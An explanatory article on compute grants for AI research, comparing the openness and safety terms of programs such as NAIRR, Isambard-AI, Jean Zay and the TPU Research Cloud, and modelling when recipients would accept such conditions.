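# Compute grants with openness and safety conditions: how they are designed, enforced and judged

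## What compute grants are and why conditions are attached

A compute grant is computing power that a government, company or foundation gives to a researcher free or at a reduced price. The grantor may offer time on a supercomputer, credit with a cloud company or the use of specialised chips, and it often sets terms. Some terms determine who can apply, while others apply to the research itself. An openness condition requires the recipient to publish findings or to release code, data or a trained model, and a safety condition requires risk review, testing, security or limits on release.

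### Compute and why AI research needs it

"Compute" means processing power and everything that delivers it. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, divides it into chips, the software that lets programmers use them, and the servers, cabling and cooling of a data centre. The most important chips for AI are accelerators, which carry out many calculations in parallel. The best known is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw video-game images. Google makes its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

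Developers train an AI model by repeatedly passing data through it and adjusting its parameters, or weights, after each pass. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Running the finished model, or inference, takes far less compute per use but adds up across millions of users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Companies paid for this growth because more training compute reduces a model's prediction error. The error falls along a power law, roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where C is training compute and α is a small positive constant. Each further cut of the same proportion therefore requires multiplying the compute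 again, and a laboratory with a handful of chips soon cannot keep up. More compute also lets researchers try more ideas, whatever the size of their models.

Universities have little compute. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable models that year, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them, identified none from academia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) links the gap to companies' growing share of the largest machines and warns of a loss of both access and independent scrutiny. Academics who have the money can still rent such machines through cloud companies.

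Researchers still disagree about whether compute is what academics lack most. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites one study in which most academic researchers did not feel primarily constrained by compute, and several others which found that unequal access to compute limits academics' participation in frontier research, the work on the most capable models. These findings are compatible, because a researcher who has never had a thousand GPUs has probably chosen questions that do not need them, and so will not report a shortage.

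### The forms a grant takes

Machine time is the oldest form of compute grant. A public centre runs a supercomputer and gives each project an allocation, a set amount of time over a fixed period. Centres commonly sort requests by size. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (2026) describes the arrangement for Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, where the national research council evaluates applications for large grants and researchers ask the operator, SURF, directly for small ones. Institutions are still adding machines. In October 2026, Georgia Tech (2026) announced the opening of Nexus, an AI supercomputer for researchers across the United States.

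Programs that offer academics AI resources now most commonly give cloud credits, a balance that the recipient can spend only with a particular company. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared ten such programs in September 2026. Six gave credits, two gave seats (user accounts on a company's finished AI product), one gave a mixture, and one gave an allocation of compute. Some credits pay for machines on which a researcher can train a model, while others pay for queries to a model that the company has already trained. A researcher who can only query a model never holds its weights, so a condition about releasing weights would not apply.

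Vouchers work much like credits, except that a government pays and the recipient spends them with approved commercial providers. India's national AI program uses vouchers. A company can also lend its own accelerators for free, as Google did in 2017.

Credits and vouchers appeal to grantors because they are convenient. Sastry and colleagues note that they need no new institution and draw on cloud companies' expertise, but can also strengthen the largest of those companies. Davies and Vipra likewise worry that vouchers risk simply subsidising incumbents. The choice also affects how grantors enforce conditions. A centre that operates its own computer can see how much each project uses and can close an account, while a ministry that hands out vouchers has to rely on someone else to provide usage data and close accounts.

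### What a condition can govern

Conditions can govern who may apply, what the project may study, how the team does the work, and what happens to the results.

Eligibility is the condition that programs state most consistently. Lavinda found explicit criteria in nine of the ten programs, and five of them admitted only certain types of institution. Limits on subject matter are also familiar. Other conditions govern how the work is done. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) describes a US grant competition, unrelated to AI research, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology paid for laser-made maps of building interiors and expected applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely and notify the occupants. Conditions can also cover what happens to the results. Recipients in Google's 2017 program were to share their research openly, while businesses that wanted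 to keep their results private (proprietary use) had a separate program.

A grantor can verify eligibility and topic before it provides any compute, but it can observe conduct only while the work is under way. Results often arrive after the recipient has used up the compute, when the grantor has little left to withhold except the next grant.

A gap in a grant's terms can let recipients use the money in harmful ways. In 2023 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development gave public housing officials money for crime prevention, including security cameras. Some officials used the cameras to track residents with facial recognition and to record lease violations that would justify evictions. Members of Congress demanded that the department intervene, but the officials had broken no rule, because the terms allowed them to buy the cameras and did not address this use. The department banned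 automated surveillance in later grants. Bateyko and Levy use the case to stress the need to plan ahead, because agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun.

They also found that agencies seldom plan for AI. Among 40,514 US federal grant notices from 2009 to 2024, they identified 407 opportunities that funded AI or encouraged its use, and only nine programs with review criteria or conditions specific to AI. Most of these were grants of money for ordinary public purposes, so the count is weak evidence about compute programs. Still, the lack of AI-specific terms appears to be a choice. No government-wide AI rule covers grantmaking, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* points out that agencies can set conditions program by program in competitive grants.

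A condition also differs from a research norm, which is a practice that researchers expect of one another, such as citing earlier work or posting code alongside a paper. Colleagues and reviewers uphold norms, mostly through reputation, no matter who paid for the work. A condition is a contract term between one recipient and one grantor, and it requires only what its wording covers. A team that posts its code at the end of a grant may be obeying the term, or it may have planned to post the code anyway, in which case the condition has added no openness. A practice that rests only on a contract can stop when the contract ends, while a norm carries over to the next project.

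### The case for steering AI through compute

Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, make the broadest argument for attaching purposes to compute. They hold that governments can influence which AI systems people build, who builds them and when, by changing who gets compute. They call this "allocation", using the word more broadly than for one project's share of machine time, and count government supercomputers among its standard examples. In their argument, policymakers prefer some uses of AI to others and can sometimes identify the people more likely to pursue those uses. Those people need compute, so supplying it moves the field in the preferred direction.

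The paper connects this to "differential technological development", the idea that society can lower its risks by developing protective technologies sooner relative to dangerous ones. For example, a government could subsidise work on cyberdefence and require recipients to open-source the defensive tools they build with subsidised compute. This openness condition would serve a safety purpose.

Compute suits this role better than data, algorithms or talent, they argue, because of four properties:

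- **Detectability.** Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips, in data centres with heavy demands for power and cooling.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can refuse others its use, and two users cannot have the same processing power at once. Published data and algorithms, by contrast, anyone can copy.
- **Quantifiability.** An overseer can count chips and measure their speed, memory and communication bandwidth.
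- **A concentrated supply chain.** One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces.

Excludability and quantifiability matter most to a grantor because they allow it to release compute in measured portions and to stop releasing it. Detectability and the concentrated supply chain matter more to a state that wants to govern chips it does not own.

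These properties also have limits. Measuring how much compute a project used does not reveal what the project was for, because a chip receives only very low-level instructions. Monitoring workloads closely could expose private or commercially sensitive information. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists as an unsolved question how anyone could give assurance that researchers use the compute they receive for its stated purpose. Excludability also applies only to the chips, so cutting off a developer's compute does not retract model weights the developer has already published.

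Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that many economists think cash is a better way to redistribute resources than goods in kind. A researcher with cash can buy whatever is scarcest, which may be an engineer rather than another GPU. Compute is the better grant mainly when the grantor cares how the recipient uses it. Sastry and colleagues expect the overwhelming majority of academic and nonprofit recipients to use subsidised compute for socially beneficial work, but they conclude that it still needs oversight, because poorly overseen science funding in other fields has paid for unjustifiably risky research. Their argument concerns what is feasible, and they call their policy ideas exploratory and disagree among themselves over which are desirable.

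### From supercomputing centres to NAIRR

Governments paid for scientific compute long before modern AI. US defence agencies supported early supercomputers, and the national laboratories used them for work ranging from climate modelling to nuclear weapons simulation. University researchers had a harder time getting access. The astrophysicist Larry Smarr had to do his calculations at a weapons laboratory or travel to Germany. In 1983, he and seven colleagues at the University of Illinois sent the US National Science Foundation (NSF) an unsolicited proposal for a centre of their own. NSF later funded five centres, including the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), whose history recounts the episode. In 1986, NSF launched NSFNET, a network connecting academics to the centres, which became the backbone of the early internet.

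The current US program for sharing such machines is ACCESS, which NCSA describes as the successor to an earlier NSF program, XSEDE. It has served more than 2,000 institutions. Yet Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of these national resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time.

Google brought this kind of grant to machine learning in May 2017. *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud* (Stone, 2017) offered selected researchers limited free time on a cluster of 1,000 Cloud TPUs. Applicants did not have to be academics. Google said it wanted to speed up open machine-learning research, but it also stood to gain, because it asked recipients for feedback on its new hardware.

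Calls for a public counterpart followed. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) argued that a "compute divide" gave elite organisations an unfair advantage and that government intervention might be necessary. At the time, a group of Stanford computer scientists was proposing a "National Research Cloud". In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), and the pilot opened in January 2024. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* lists as partners ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, including Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic. The pilot first supported research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and applications in healthcare and in environmental and infrastructure sustainability. From the start it had one track for open research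 and another, NAIRR Secure, for projects that need privacy and security protections.

In its first two and a half years, the NAIRR pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, with AI resources. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the centre will coordinate the agencies, companies and universities that supply resources, run a single national portal, support users, and move suitable parts of the pilot into long-term infrastructure. NSF will also coordinate NAIRR with a new program of state and regional AI hubs, which is meant to widen access to compute.

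NAIRR's figures, like most such figures, show how many people and projects the program reached. Seven of the ten programs that Lavinda examined reported no measure of use or outcome. It is therefore unclear whether conditions change what researchers do or mostly attract people who would have worked that way anyway, which is the most important question for anyone who designs or judges them. If conditions do change behaviour, it is also an open question whether they could be used to set safety requirements for frontier AI research, since its main developers buy their own compute.

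## Choosing what recipients must make open

Anyone who writes an openness condition has to decide what recipients must open, how binding the wording is, when recipients must comply, which exceptions apply, and whether other people may use the result commercially. Existing programs have made quite different choices, and most have left at least one of these questions undecided.

The main evidence on which conditions are common comes from Davies and Vipra's study of public compute, meaning government-funded compute for particular groups. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in places including Canada, the EU, India, the UK and the US, held two expert roundtables, and published their findings in stages in 2024 and 2025. Officials in most jurisdictions were still exploring what conditions to set. The most common requirements were open publication and the use of particular licences.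 Few programs took equity or a share of profits, or restricted later commercial use. Davies and Vipra attribute this to the programs' focus on basic research.

These findings rank the conditions but give no counts, and they depend on what the interviewees knew. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024), an earlier briefing from the same project, tabulates the access conditions of six jurisdictions. Only the EU's entry includes a publication requirement. France's entry lists national interests, strategic sectors and public-private partnerships, but French terms dated May 2023 already required users of the national supercomputers to publish. The interviews therefore show which conditions policymakers tend to start with, but the wording of each program's terms determines what a recipient must do.

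### What to open

Compute grants usually require recipients to publish their results. Jean Zay, France's main public supercomputer for AI research, is free for academic and private researchers who practise open science. *Nouvelle offre de services pour l’hébergement de moyens informatiques* (Lavallée, 2024) equates open science with publishing the results. The 2023 terms from GENCI, the public body that buys France's national supercomputers and allocates time on them, require work done with this machine time to lead to a publication, but do not mention code or weights.

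A paper is the easiest thing to ask for. Most academics want to publish anyway, reviewers check the work, and the grantor needs no technical staff to see that a paper exists. But with only a paper about an AI model, readers cannot run the model and have to take the reported test scores on trust.

Code lets other researchers look for errors and reuse the method, but anyone who wants the trained model has to repeat the training run. In 2025 the French company LightOn used 800,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips to train a single system on Jean Zay, according to GENCI's *2025, année charnière pour l’Intelligence artificielle au service de la science* (2026). At the end of 2022 GENCI valued an hour on the older A100 chip at 72 euro cents. Even at that rate, 800,000 hours come to €576,000, which few academic groups could spend to check someone else's result.

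The best argument for requiring recipients to release model weights is that most of the value of the granted compute ends up in them, so releasing them shares the grant with everyone who can download them. The objections are that the recipient gives up an asset it might have sold, and that nobody can recall weights once they are public. The second objection matters most for models with dangerous capabilities, which need their own exceptions.

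Training data is the hardest thing to require recipients to release. Outsiders can use it to check what a model learned from and whether test questions leaked into the training set, but researchers often train on data that belongs to others. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI, the largest machine in the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), forbid users to infringe copyright or take data without the owner's permission. Requiring recipients to release all training data would put many projects in conflict with such rules. It is more workable to require a full description of the data and the release of any data the team created itself.

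A grantor can also provide some openness without relying on the recipient, by publishing information about the projects it supports. The NAIRR Pilot posts each project's title, abstract and lead researcher on its website. GENCI has put descriptions of 10,000 projects online (*10,000 open science projects in open data*, 2023). *Schedule 1* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK government's research funding agency, provides for publishing the contents of funded proposals. Such a list costs little to publish and gives outsiders a starting point for asking what came of each project.

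Some programs do not require recipients to publish their work. EuroHPC is the joint body through which the EU and participating states run shared supercomputers, including a group of AI-optimised centres called AI Factories. According to EuroHPC's general FAQ, AI Factory users agree to acknowledge the compute in related publications, contribute to dissemination events and submit a report. Individual calls can add conditions, but under the general terms a user could finish a project without releasing anything beyond what it chose to present at an event.

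The scope of an openness clause depends largely on the noun it uses. Programs ask for "research", "results", "products" or "publications", and none of the clauses discussed here mentions model weights. "Results" could mean findings, which a paper conveys, or everything the project produced, including the model. Davies and Vipra avoid this ambiguity by suggesting that programs might require users to publish research findings and also to share trained models.

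Funders of ordinary research have gone further in setting separate rules for each type of output. NASA's (2023) plan for public access to research has one rule for papers, another for the data behind them and a less strict one for software. A compute program could also set separate rules, for example by requiring a paper from every project and weights only from projects that train a model.

### How binding to make the wording

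Google's TPU Research Cloud, which began in 2017 under another name, has one of the more permissive openness conditions. According to Google's *FAQ*, the company expects participants to share their research through "peer-reviewed publications, open source code, blog posts, or other means". The program's main page, *TPU Research Cloud*, repeats the clause and gives the aim as "open research breakthroughs". The condition is hard to breach because "other means" would presumably include a conference talk or a public video.

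Funders have good reasons to write that recipients are "expected" to publish, rather than required to. Some projects fail, and some papers never pass peer review. A strict duty to publish would put those recipients in breach through no fault of their own, and might steer applicants towards projects that are likely to produce publishable results. Davies and Vipra likewise warn against requirements so restrictive that they deter valuable research. An expectation is also easy to administer, because nobody has to decide whether a recipient has met it.

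"Must" is more useful when someone has a reason to resist. A company may prefer to keep its methods private, and an academic may have an industrial partner that wants the results held back. A firm duty lets the academic tell the partner that the matter was settled when the grant began. It also lets the grantor treat recipients alike. GENCI uses "must" for both companies and universities. On a page that still links to the 2023 terms, it tells businesses that accepting free hours means publishing their results.

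NAIRR's first call, in 2024, expected teams to publish in the open scientific literature or otherwise share their results publicly, and it required all project results to be "open and publishable". This division is sensible because a team can keep secrets out of its work but cannot make a journal accept it. The weakness is that a team can produce publishable results and never release them, which meets the requirement and misses only the expectation.

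Whether a term is binding depends on the type of document it appears in as well as its verb. When users of Isambard-AI click to accept the access terms, they enter a contract with the University of Bristol on behalf of their institution. In it, they "undertake to disseminate the useful results" of their research to the public and to others who could benefit. The university could try to enforce that promise, whereas a line in an FAQ mostly tells applicants how the program works.

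Qualifying phrases can weaken even a firm verb. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* page restates NAIRR's later terms for its researchers. These terms keep the sentence about open and publishable results and add that NAIRR expects teams to make all project products publicly available "to the extent possible". The addition widens the duty from results to products but lets recipients decide how far it goes.

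A grantor can also reward openness when selecting projects. In its first call, NAIRR asked applicants where and when they planned to publish. In UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* call, which offers awards of up to 10,000 GPU hours, assessors consider how a project's outputs will contribute to wider research or innovation. Scoring the plan lets applicants propose the kind of release that suits their work. But unless the grantor writes the plan into the award, a team can receive compute for a good plan and keep it without carrying the plan out.

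### When the duty falls due

Programs are more precise about when recipients must report than about when they must release their work. GENCI requires an activity report within six months after the allocation ends. The report must list publications that came from the grant, but GENCI sets no deadline for publishing them. NAIRR's first call asked for short updates after one and three months, plus a three-page final report. The openness clauses for Isambard-AI and the TPU Research Cloud contain no dates.

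Without a deadline, recipients can delay release indefinitely by saying that a paper is coming. The simplest remedy is to require release at publication. NASA allows no embargo on papers and requires the supporting data to be in a public archive when the paper appears. This suits researchers, who can keep their data private until they get credit for the finding, and it lets readers check the paper while it is new. But a team that never publishes doesn't have to release its data.

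A fixed deadline, such as six months after the compute runs out, applies to every team, but it fits less well with peer review, which can easily take longer than the project did. NAIRR intended its first projects to finish within six months, and later allowed twelve. Funders can solve this by accepting a manuscript before review. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already treats "interim research products", which include preprints, as a legitimate output of a grant if the researchers make them public. NIH also lets applicants cite them in later funding applications, which gives researchers an incentive to post early.

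A fixed release date is easier to defend for weights and code than for papers, because no outside reviewer has to approve the files. A designer might therefore require the model to be released a set number of months after the allocation ends, without fixing a date for the paper. The gap should be long enough for the team to test and document the model, but not much longer, because the release is less valuable once newer models have overtaken it.

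### Which exceptions to allow

The most common reason to ask for an exception is commercial. NAIRR's first call dealt with this before the grant began. Lead researchers who believed a project would produce intellectual property they could commercialise had to contact the resource provider directly and use providers that could accommodate such work, some of which charge for closed work. The arrangement keeps the public program simple because everyone in it works under the same rule. But it relies on researchers to predict whether their work will have commercial value, and a team may discover only at the end that it has something to sell.

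"To the extent possible" handles unexpected problems late in a project better, because it covers any obstacle. But NAIRR's restated terms don't specify who judges what is possible. A team that finds release inconvenient and a team that has promised a hospital confidentiality can both invoke the phrase, and a grantor might struggle to tell them apart from their final reports.

Another approach is to exempt small grants. *Access Jean Zay*, a guide by the French climate research institute IPSL for its own users, describes such a rule on the fast track, which gives researchers smaller allocations. Projects did not have to produce a publication if they requested at most 10,000 GPU hours and used no more than 48 GPUs at once. The rule is probably out of date, because GENCI's 2023 terms contain no such exemption and set the fast track's ceiling at 50,000 GPU hours. There is still a case for an exemption,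 because researchers also use the fast track to adapt and tune their code for a new machine, which rarely produces anything worth a paper. But a team might split one large project into several small ones to qualify.

Other exceptions come from the law. NASA applies its own requirements to software releases, and Isambard-AI users must comply with export controls, data protection law and duties of confidentiality. If an openness condition doesn't address these duties, recipients have to work out which obligation takes priority.

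Most of these problems are easier to settle before the award than after it. Applicants usually know by then whether their data is confidential or a partner has a claim on the model. The funder could ask about this on the application form, and a named official could approve written exceptions that cover particular files and expire on a set date. The grant terms could then rely less on general qualifiers. The same official could handle unforeseen cases, including results that turn out to be dangerous.

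### Whether others may use the result commercially

The right to use a published file depends on its licence, which is presumably why particular licences rank alongside publication in Davies and Vipra's interviews. The Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY) permits any use, including commercial use, as long as the user credits the author. NIH strongly encourages either CC BY or a dedication to the public domain for interim research products. None of the compute programs' clauses compared here specifies a licence for the recipient's output.

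Davies and Vipra favour allowing commercial applications once recipients have published their findings and shared their models. They worry about what they call value capture, in which public investment mainly benefits private interests. A non-commercial licence could guard against this by stopping a large company from building a product on a model that taxpayers paid for. But it may most restrict small firms, the businesses a government would most like to help, because a large company can often afford to train its own version and a small firm cannot. Commercial use is also hard to define when a private hospital uses a model for diagnosis or a university spins out a company.

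Funders must separately decide what recipients may sell, and GENCI is generous. Companies ran 12% of the AI projects on its accelerators in 2025 and used 21% of the hours, but they used 70% of the hours on Jean Zay's newest partition. One of them, LightOn, trained a system there called Scribe and built it into its commercial platform, Paradigm, which staff of the Île-de-France regional government use to help draft summaries. GENCI presents this as a success. Its page for companies also lists BLOOM, a language model whose makers released the weights for anyone to download. Recipients had to publish their results, but no condition covered weights, so LightOn could use Scribe commercially and BLOOM's makers could release their model openly.

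The British terms are harder to reconcile. Users of Isambard-AI agree "to not use the System for any commercial use" and to avoid research for private or commercial gain. They keep the intellectual property in what they produce. Yet UKRI (2025) offered small and medium-sized firms up to 20,000 GPU hours on AIRR machines for early-stage development of AI products before market launch. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), which lists no duty to publish, also admitted industrial research, in awards of up to 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI itself. It is difficult to see how a firm develops a product without commercial gain in mind, even if a product not yet on the market is arguably not yet in commercial use. The award terms that UKRI sends with the offer letter may resolve the conflict for each recipient, but an answer in the call would be more useful to firms deciding whether to apply.

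### The terms side by side

| Program and source | What recipients open | Force of the wording | When due | Exceptions | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU Research Cloud: Google | Research, by papers, code, blog posts "or other means" | "Expected" | No date | None stated | No rule stated |
| NAIRR, first call (2024): NAIRR Pilot | Project results | Publication "expected"; results "must be open and publishable" | Applicant proposes a timetable; final report after the award | Projects likely to yield commercial property go to the resource provider | Seeks "pre-competitive" results |
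| NAIRR, later terms: Columbia University | Results and "all project products" | Results "must" be open; release of products "expected" | Final report on completion; no date for release | Products only "to the extent possible" | No rule restated |
| Isambard-AI (UK AIRR): University of Bristol | "Useful results"; also "all results" | "Undertake" and "must" | No date | None in the clause; duties of confidentiality, copyright and data protection apply | No commercial use of the machine; users keep their rights |
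| Jean Zay (France): GENCI | Results, through publication | "Must" (in translation) | Report within six months of the end; no date for publication | None stated | Companies may use it if they publish |
| AI Factories (EU), general FAQ: EuroHPC | Acknowledgement, dissemination events, a report | Users "commit to" these | Report after the allocation ends | Vary by call | Varies by call; industry has its own call |

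Philanthropic programs face the same choices, and one large program has yet to announce its decisions. In November 2026, NCSA (2026) reported a $334 million grant from Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, for a supercomputer called Garnet. NCSA expects it to start operating in mid-2027 as part of a network for ambitious science that benefits the public. In the announcement, NCSA promises expert support and durable software but states no openness condition for users. If the program announced its terms before the first allocations, applicants could plan for them.

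### One project under each text

Suppose a university team trains a language model with a compute grant. When the compute runs out, the team writes a blog post that explains the method, gives the model's test scores and credits the grantor. The team releases no paper, code, data or weights because it would rather keep the model to itself for now.

Google's clause is satisfied, since blog posts are on its list. The team would still owe Google feedback on the hardware.

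The post would probably also satisfy NAIRR's first call. It shares the findings publicly, and they contain nothing secret, so they are open and publishable. The team might not have been eligible if it was withholding the weights to sell them, because NAIRR directed such projects elsewhere.

NAIRR's later terms are stricter. They mention products as well as results, so "products" has to cover something more, most naturally a trained model. The team could have uploaded the weights and chose not to, so it can hardly claim that release was impossible. On a plain reading, it has fallen short of what NAIRR expects, although it has arguably complied with the part of the clause that uses "must".

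The Isambard-AI terms support the same conclusion with different wording. Users must make all results freely available for wider societal benefit, and a post that describes a model does not make the model available. The terms also define the user's "Material" to include computational results derived from using the machine, which describes a set of weights well. The university has the stronger argument, although the team could reasonably reply that research funders usually mean findings when they write "results", and that the dissemination clause does not use the defined term "Material".

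Jean Zay's terms are the only ones under which the form of the announcement matters more than the missing weights. GENCI wants a publication and its DOI (the permanent identifier that journals and archives give to a paper), and prescribes an acknowledgement for scientific publications. An ordinary blog post has no DOI, so the team would probably have to write a paper, after which it could keep the weights private.

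The post barely affects the team's obligations to an AI Factory. It contains the required acknowledgement, and the team must still submit a report and contribute to dissemination events, as it would if it had released everything.

The results change if the team produces something other than a blog post:

| Text | Blog post only | Paper, no weights | Weights, no paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
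| NAIRR Pilot, 2024 | Probably meets it | Meets it | Probably meets it |
| Columbia University, later NAIRR terms | Probably falls short | Probably falls short | Probably meets it |
| University of Bristol | Probably falls short | Probably falls short | Probably meets it |
| GENCI | Probably falls short | Meets it | Probably falls short |
| EuroHPC | Event and report still due | Event and report still due | Event and report still due |

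"Probably" appears so often because the texts don't define their key nouns. A grantor that wants the weights can remove most of the doubt with a more specific clause, such as "Within six months of the end of the allocation, the recipient must place the final weights of any model trained under this grant, with the code needed to run it, in a public repository, under a licence that permits commercial use, unless the program office has approved an exception in writing." Neither the blog post nor a paper without weights would satisfy this clause. A project that trains no model would have no obligation under it, so the program would still need a separate requirement to publish findings.

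## Weighing the grant against what the condition costs

A clear requirement to release weights costs some recipients far more than others. A university team may lose nothing by releasing a model, while a company may lose the product it hoped to sell. A grant designer can estimate who will accept the requirement, and whose behaviour it will change, by comparing three sums of money.

### When a recipient accepts

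Let G be what the compute is worth to the recipient, L what the recipient loses by meeting the condition, and A what it spends on paperwork, including the application and reports. L is measured against what the recipient would have done with the same results if it had been free to choose. If a team would have published anyway, its L is zero, even though preparing a release takes work.

A recipient that declines the grant gains and loses nothing. A recipient that accepts it gains G and gives up L and A, so it comes out ahead by G − L − A. It therefore accepts if

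G ≥ L + A.

The same rule can be written as L ≤ G − A, which gives the most that the condition can cost before the recipient walks away. But a condition that costs nothing does not change anything either. The condition alters behaviour only if

0 < L ≤ G − A.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a program offers three recipients compute worth $200,000 each, and the paperwork costs each of them $10,000.

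| Recipient (invented) | L | Smallest grant it would accept (L + A) | Gain from accepting (G − L − A) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | $0 | $10,000 | $190,000 | Accepts, and publishes as it would have anyway |
| Start-up | $100,000 | $110,000 | $90,000 | Accepts, and releases work it would have kept private |
| Large company | $5 million | $5.01 million | −$4.81 million | Declines, and keeps its work private |

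The condition changes only the start-up's behavior. The academic's grant may support excellent research, but it does not lead to any extra openness. The program would have to offer the large company about 25 times as much compute to get it to accept the condition. A program that funded only academics like this one could report full compliance even though its condition had no effect.

G often differs from the list price of the compute. The US Department of Energy's INCITE program awards very large allocations on the supercomputers at its Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. It provides only machine time and storage, so applicants must already have the money for staff. They must also show that their runs can use a large part of the machine, in most cases at least 20%. A team without the engineers to do that would get little from the award. For a small firm, G may be higher than the market price.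 Davies and Vipra note that even modest GPU resources can be transformative for start-ups, which often cannot afford cloud rates.

In a competitive program, applicants also pay for most of the paperwork before they know whether they have won. INCITE (2024) states that historically only the top quarter to a third of new proposals have received awards. If the chance of winning is p and applicants do all the paperwork when they apply, an applicant goes ahead only if p(G − L) ≥ A, or L ≤ G − A/p. With the invented figures and a one-in-four chance, the highest tolerable L drops from $190,000 to $160,000. At those odds, cutting the cost of applying by a dollar raises this limit by four dollars, while adding a dollar to the grant raises it by one. Shortening the application form may therefore be the cheapest way to attract applicants who would otherwise find the condition too costly.

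The designer has the most control over L, because it depends on what the condition requires. A start-up that sells access to a model might lose its whole business if it had to release the weights at once, but much less if it could wait a year. It might lose almost nothing if it only had to publish a paper without the weights. But only the recipient knows its L, and it has a reason to exaggerate when it asks for softer terms.

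### Free if published, full price if not

DOE avoids this difficulty by letting users choose between publishing and paying. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its research facilities charge no user fees for non-proprietary work if the user intends to publish the results in the open literature. Proprietary work requires "full cost recovery", meaning the user pays what the facility spends to provide the service.

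INCITE applies the same rule to supercomputers. According to its FAQ for the 2027 awards, INCITE does not charge non-proprietary projects but expects their users to publish in open, peer-reviewed literature, while proprietary projects pay the full cost. In 2008, INCITE already required researchers on non-proprietary projects to intend to publish and charged full cost for proprietary use.

INCITE charges the full cost for proprietary use, which it defines as using the machines to generate data or results that the user wants to designate as proprietary. Bringing in secret software or input data doesn't count by itself, so a company can run its own confidential code for free if it publishes the output. INCITE does not mention model weights, but the weights of a model trained on the machine are arguably "data" that the machine generated. If so, a company that published a paper but kept the weights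 secret would owe the full cost.

Under this rule, a user that publishes its results loses L, and one that keeps them secret pays the full-cost charge, F. A user that wants the machine therefore publishes if L is less than F. Suppose F is $200,000 for the three invented recipients. The academic publishes and pays nothing. The start-up also publishes, because it would rather lose $100,000 than pay $200,000. The large company can now take part without a public subsidy by paying $200,000 and keeping its results secret. If it can rent similar machines elsewhere for less than F, it will presumably do that instead, so the charge for secrecy can never be much higher than the market rate.

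With this arrangement, the grantor does not have to estimate anyone's L, because users' choice of agreement shows whether their L is above or below F. Users who pay under DOE's proprietary agreement can keep their technical data private, with limited exceptions, and keep the rights to new inventions.

Secrecy also has drawbacks beyond the fee. Staff at Berkeley Lab, another DOE laboratory, may take part only in non-proprietary research, so a user who wants secrecy gives up some expert help. INCITE puts proprietary proposals through the same peer review and reporting as the others. An applicant cannot include confidential information in the online proposal. If reviewers need to see it, the applicant has to arrange a non-disclosure agreement at least a month before the deadline and accept that reviewers from universities and industry will read the material. For the most secretive companies,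 this may be a bigger obstacle than the fee.

Berkeley Lab reports that nearly all user projects at its Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience centre, are non-proprietary. This is weak evidence that the price of proprietary access persuades people to publish, because many of the users are probably academics who would have published anyway. It does show that a facility can offer paid proprietary access while most of its projects remain open.

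The rule has two weaknesses. First, full cost recovery reimburses the facility but doesn't replace the machine time. INCITE allocates all its available time when it announces the awards, so open projects can't use the hours that proprietary projects buy. Second, the rule is hardest on firms with a valuable secret and no cash. A start-up whose L is $300,000 would rather pay the $200,000 than publish, but it may need a public program precisely because it doesn't have $200,000 to spend on compute.

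### Free time for companies, and who keeps the value

Some governments give companies compute without asking for openness or payment. The EU's AI Factories have an industrial innovation call open only to companies, and EuroHPC provides the computing time for free. Its general terms do not require users to release code or weights. Applying also looks manageable, since EuroHPC assesses applications for its Playground and Fast Lane modes as they arrive and sets two cut-off dates a month for Large Scale access, whereas INCITE holds one competition a year. The UK has also offered machine time to small and medium-sized firms.

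With L close to zero and A small, almost any firm that can use the compute will accept the grant. It increases industrial activity but not openness, which is reasonable if industrial growth is the aim.

The main objection to these programs is value capture. Davies and Vipra write that private users can benefit directly from the facilities or commercialise the research that comes out of them. They are most worried about large technology companies that train and run models on public systems and keep all the value. They add that suppliers can capture value too, because governments buy chips from a highly concentrated industry. According to their interviewees, some voucher-style programs end up subsidising deals between large domestic companies that want to train models and large foreign hardware suppliers. An openness condition returns part of the user's gain to the public, but it doesn't change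 how much money goes to chip suppliers.

Defenders of unconditional access reply that start-ups would not apply if they had to give their work away. The model supports this argument in some cases. In the invented example, a start-up with an L of $300,000 would lose $110,000 by accepting the conditional grant, so it would not apply, and the public would get neither its own model nor the new business.

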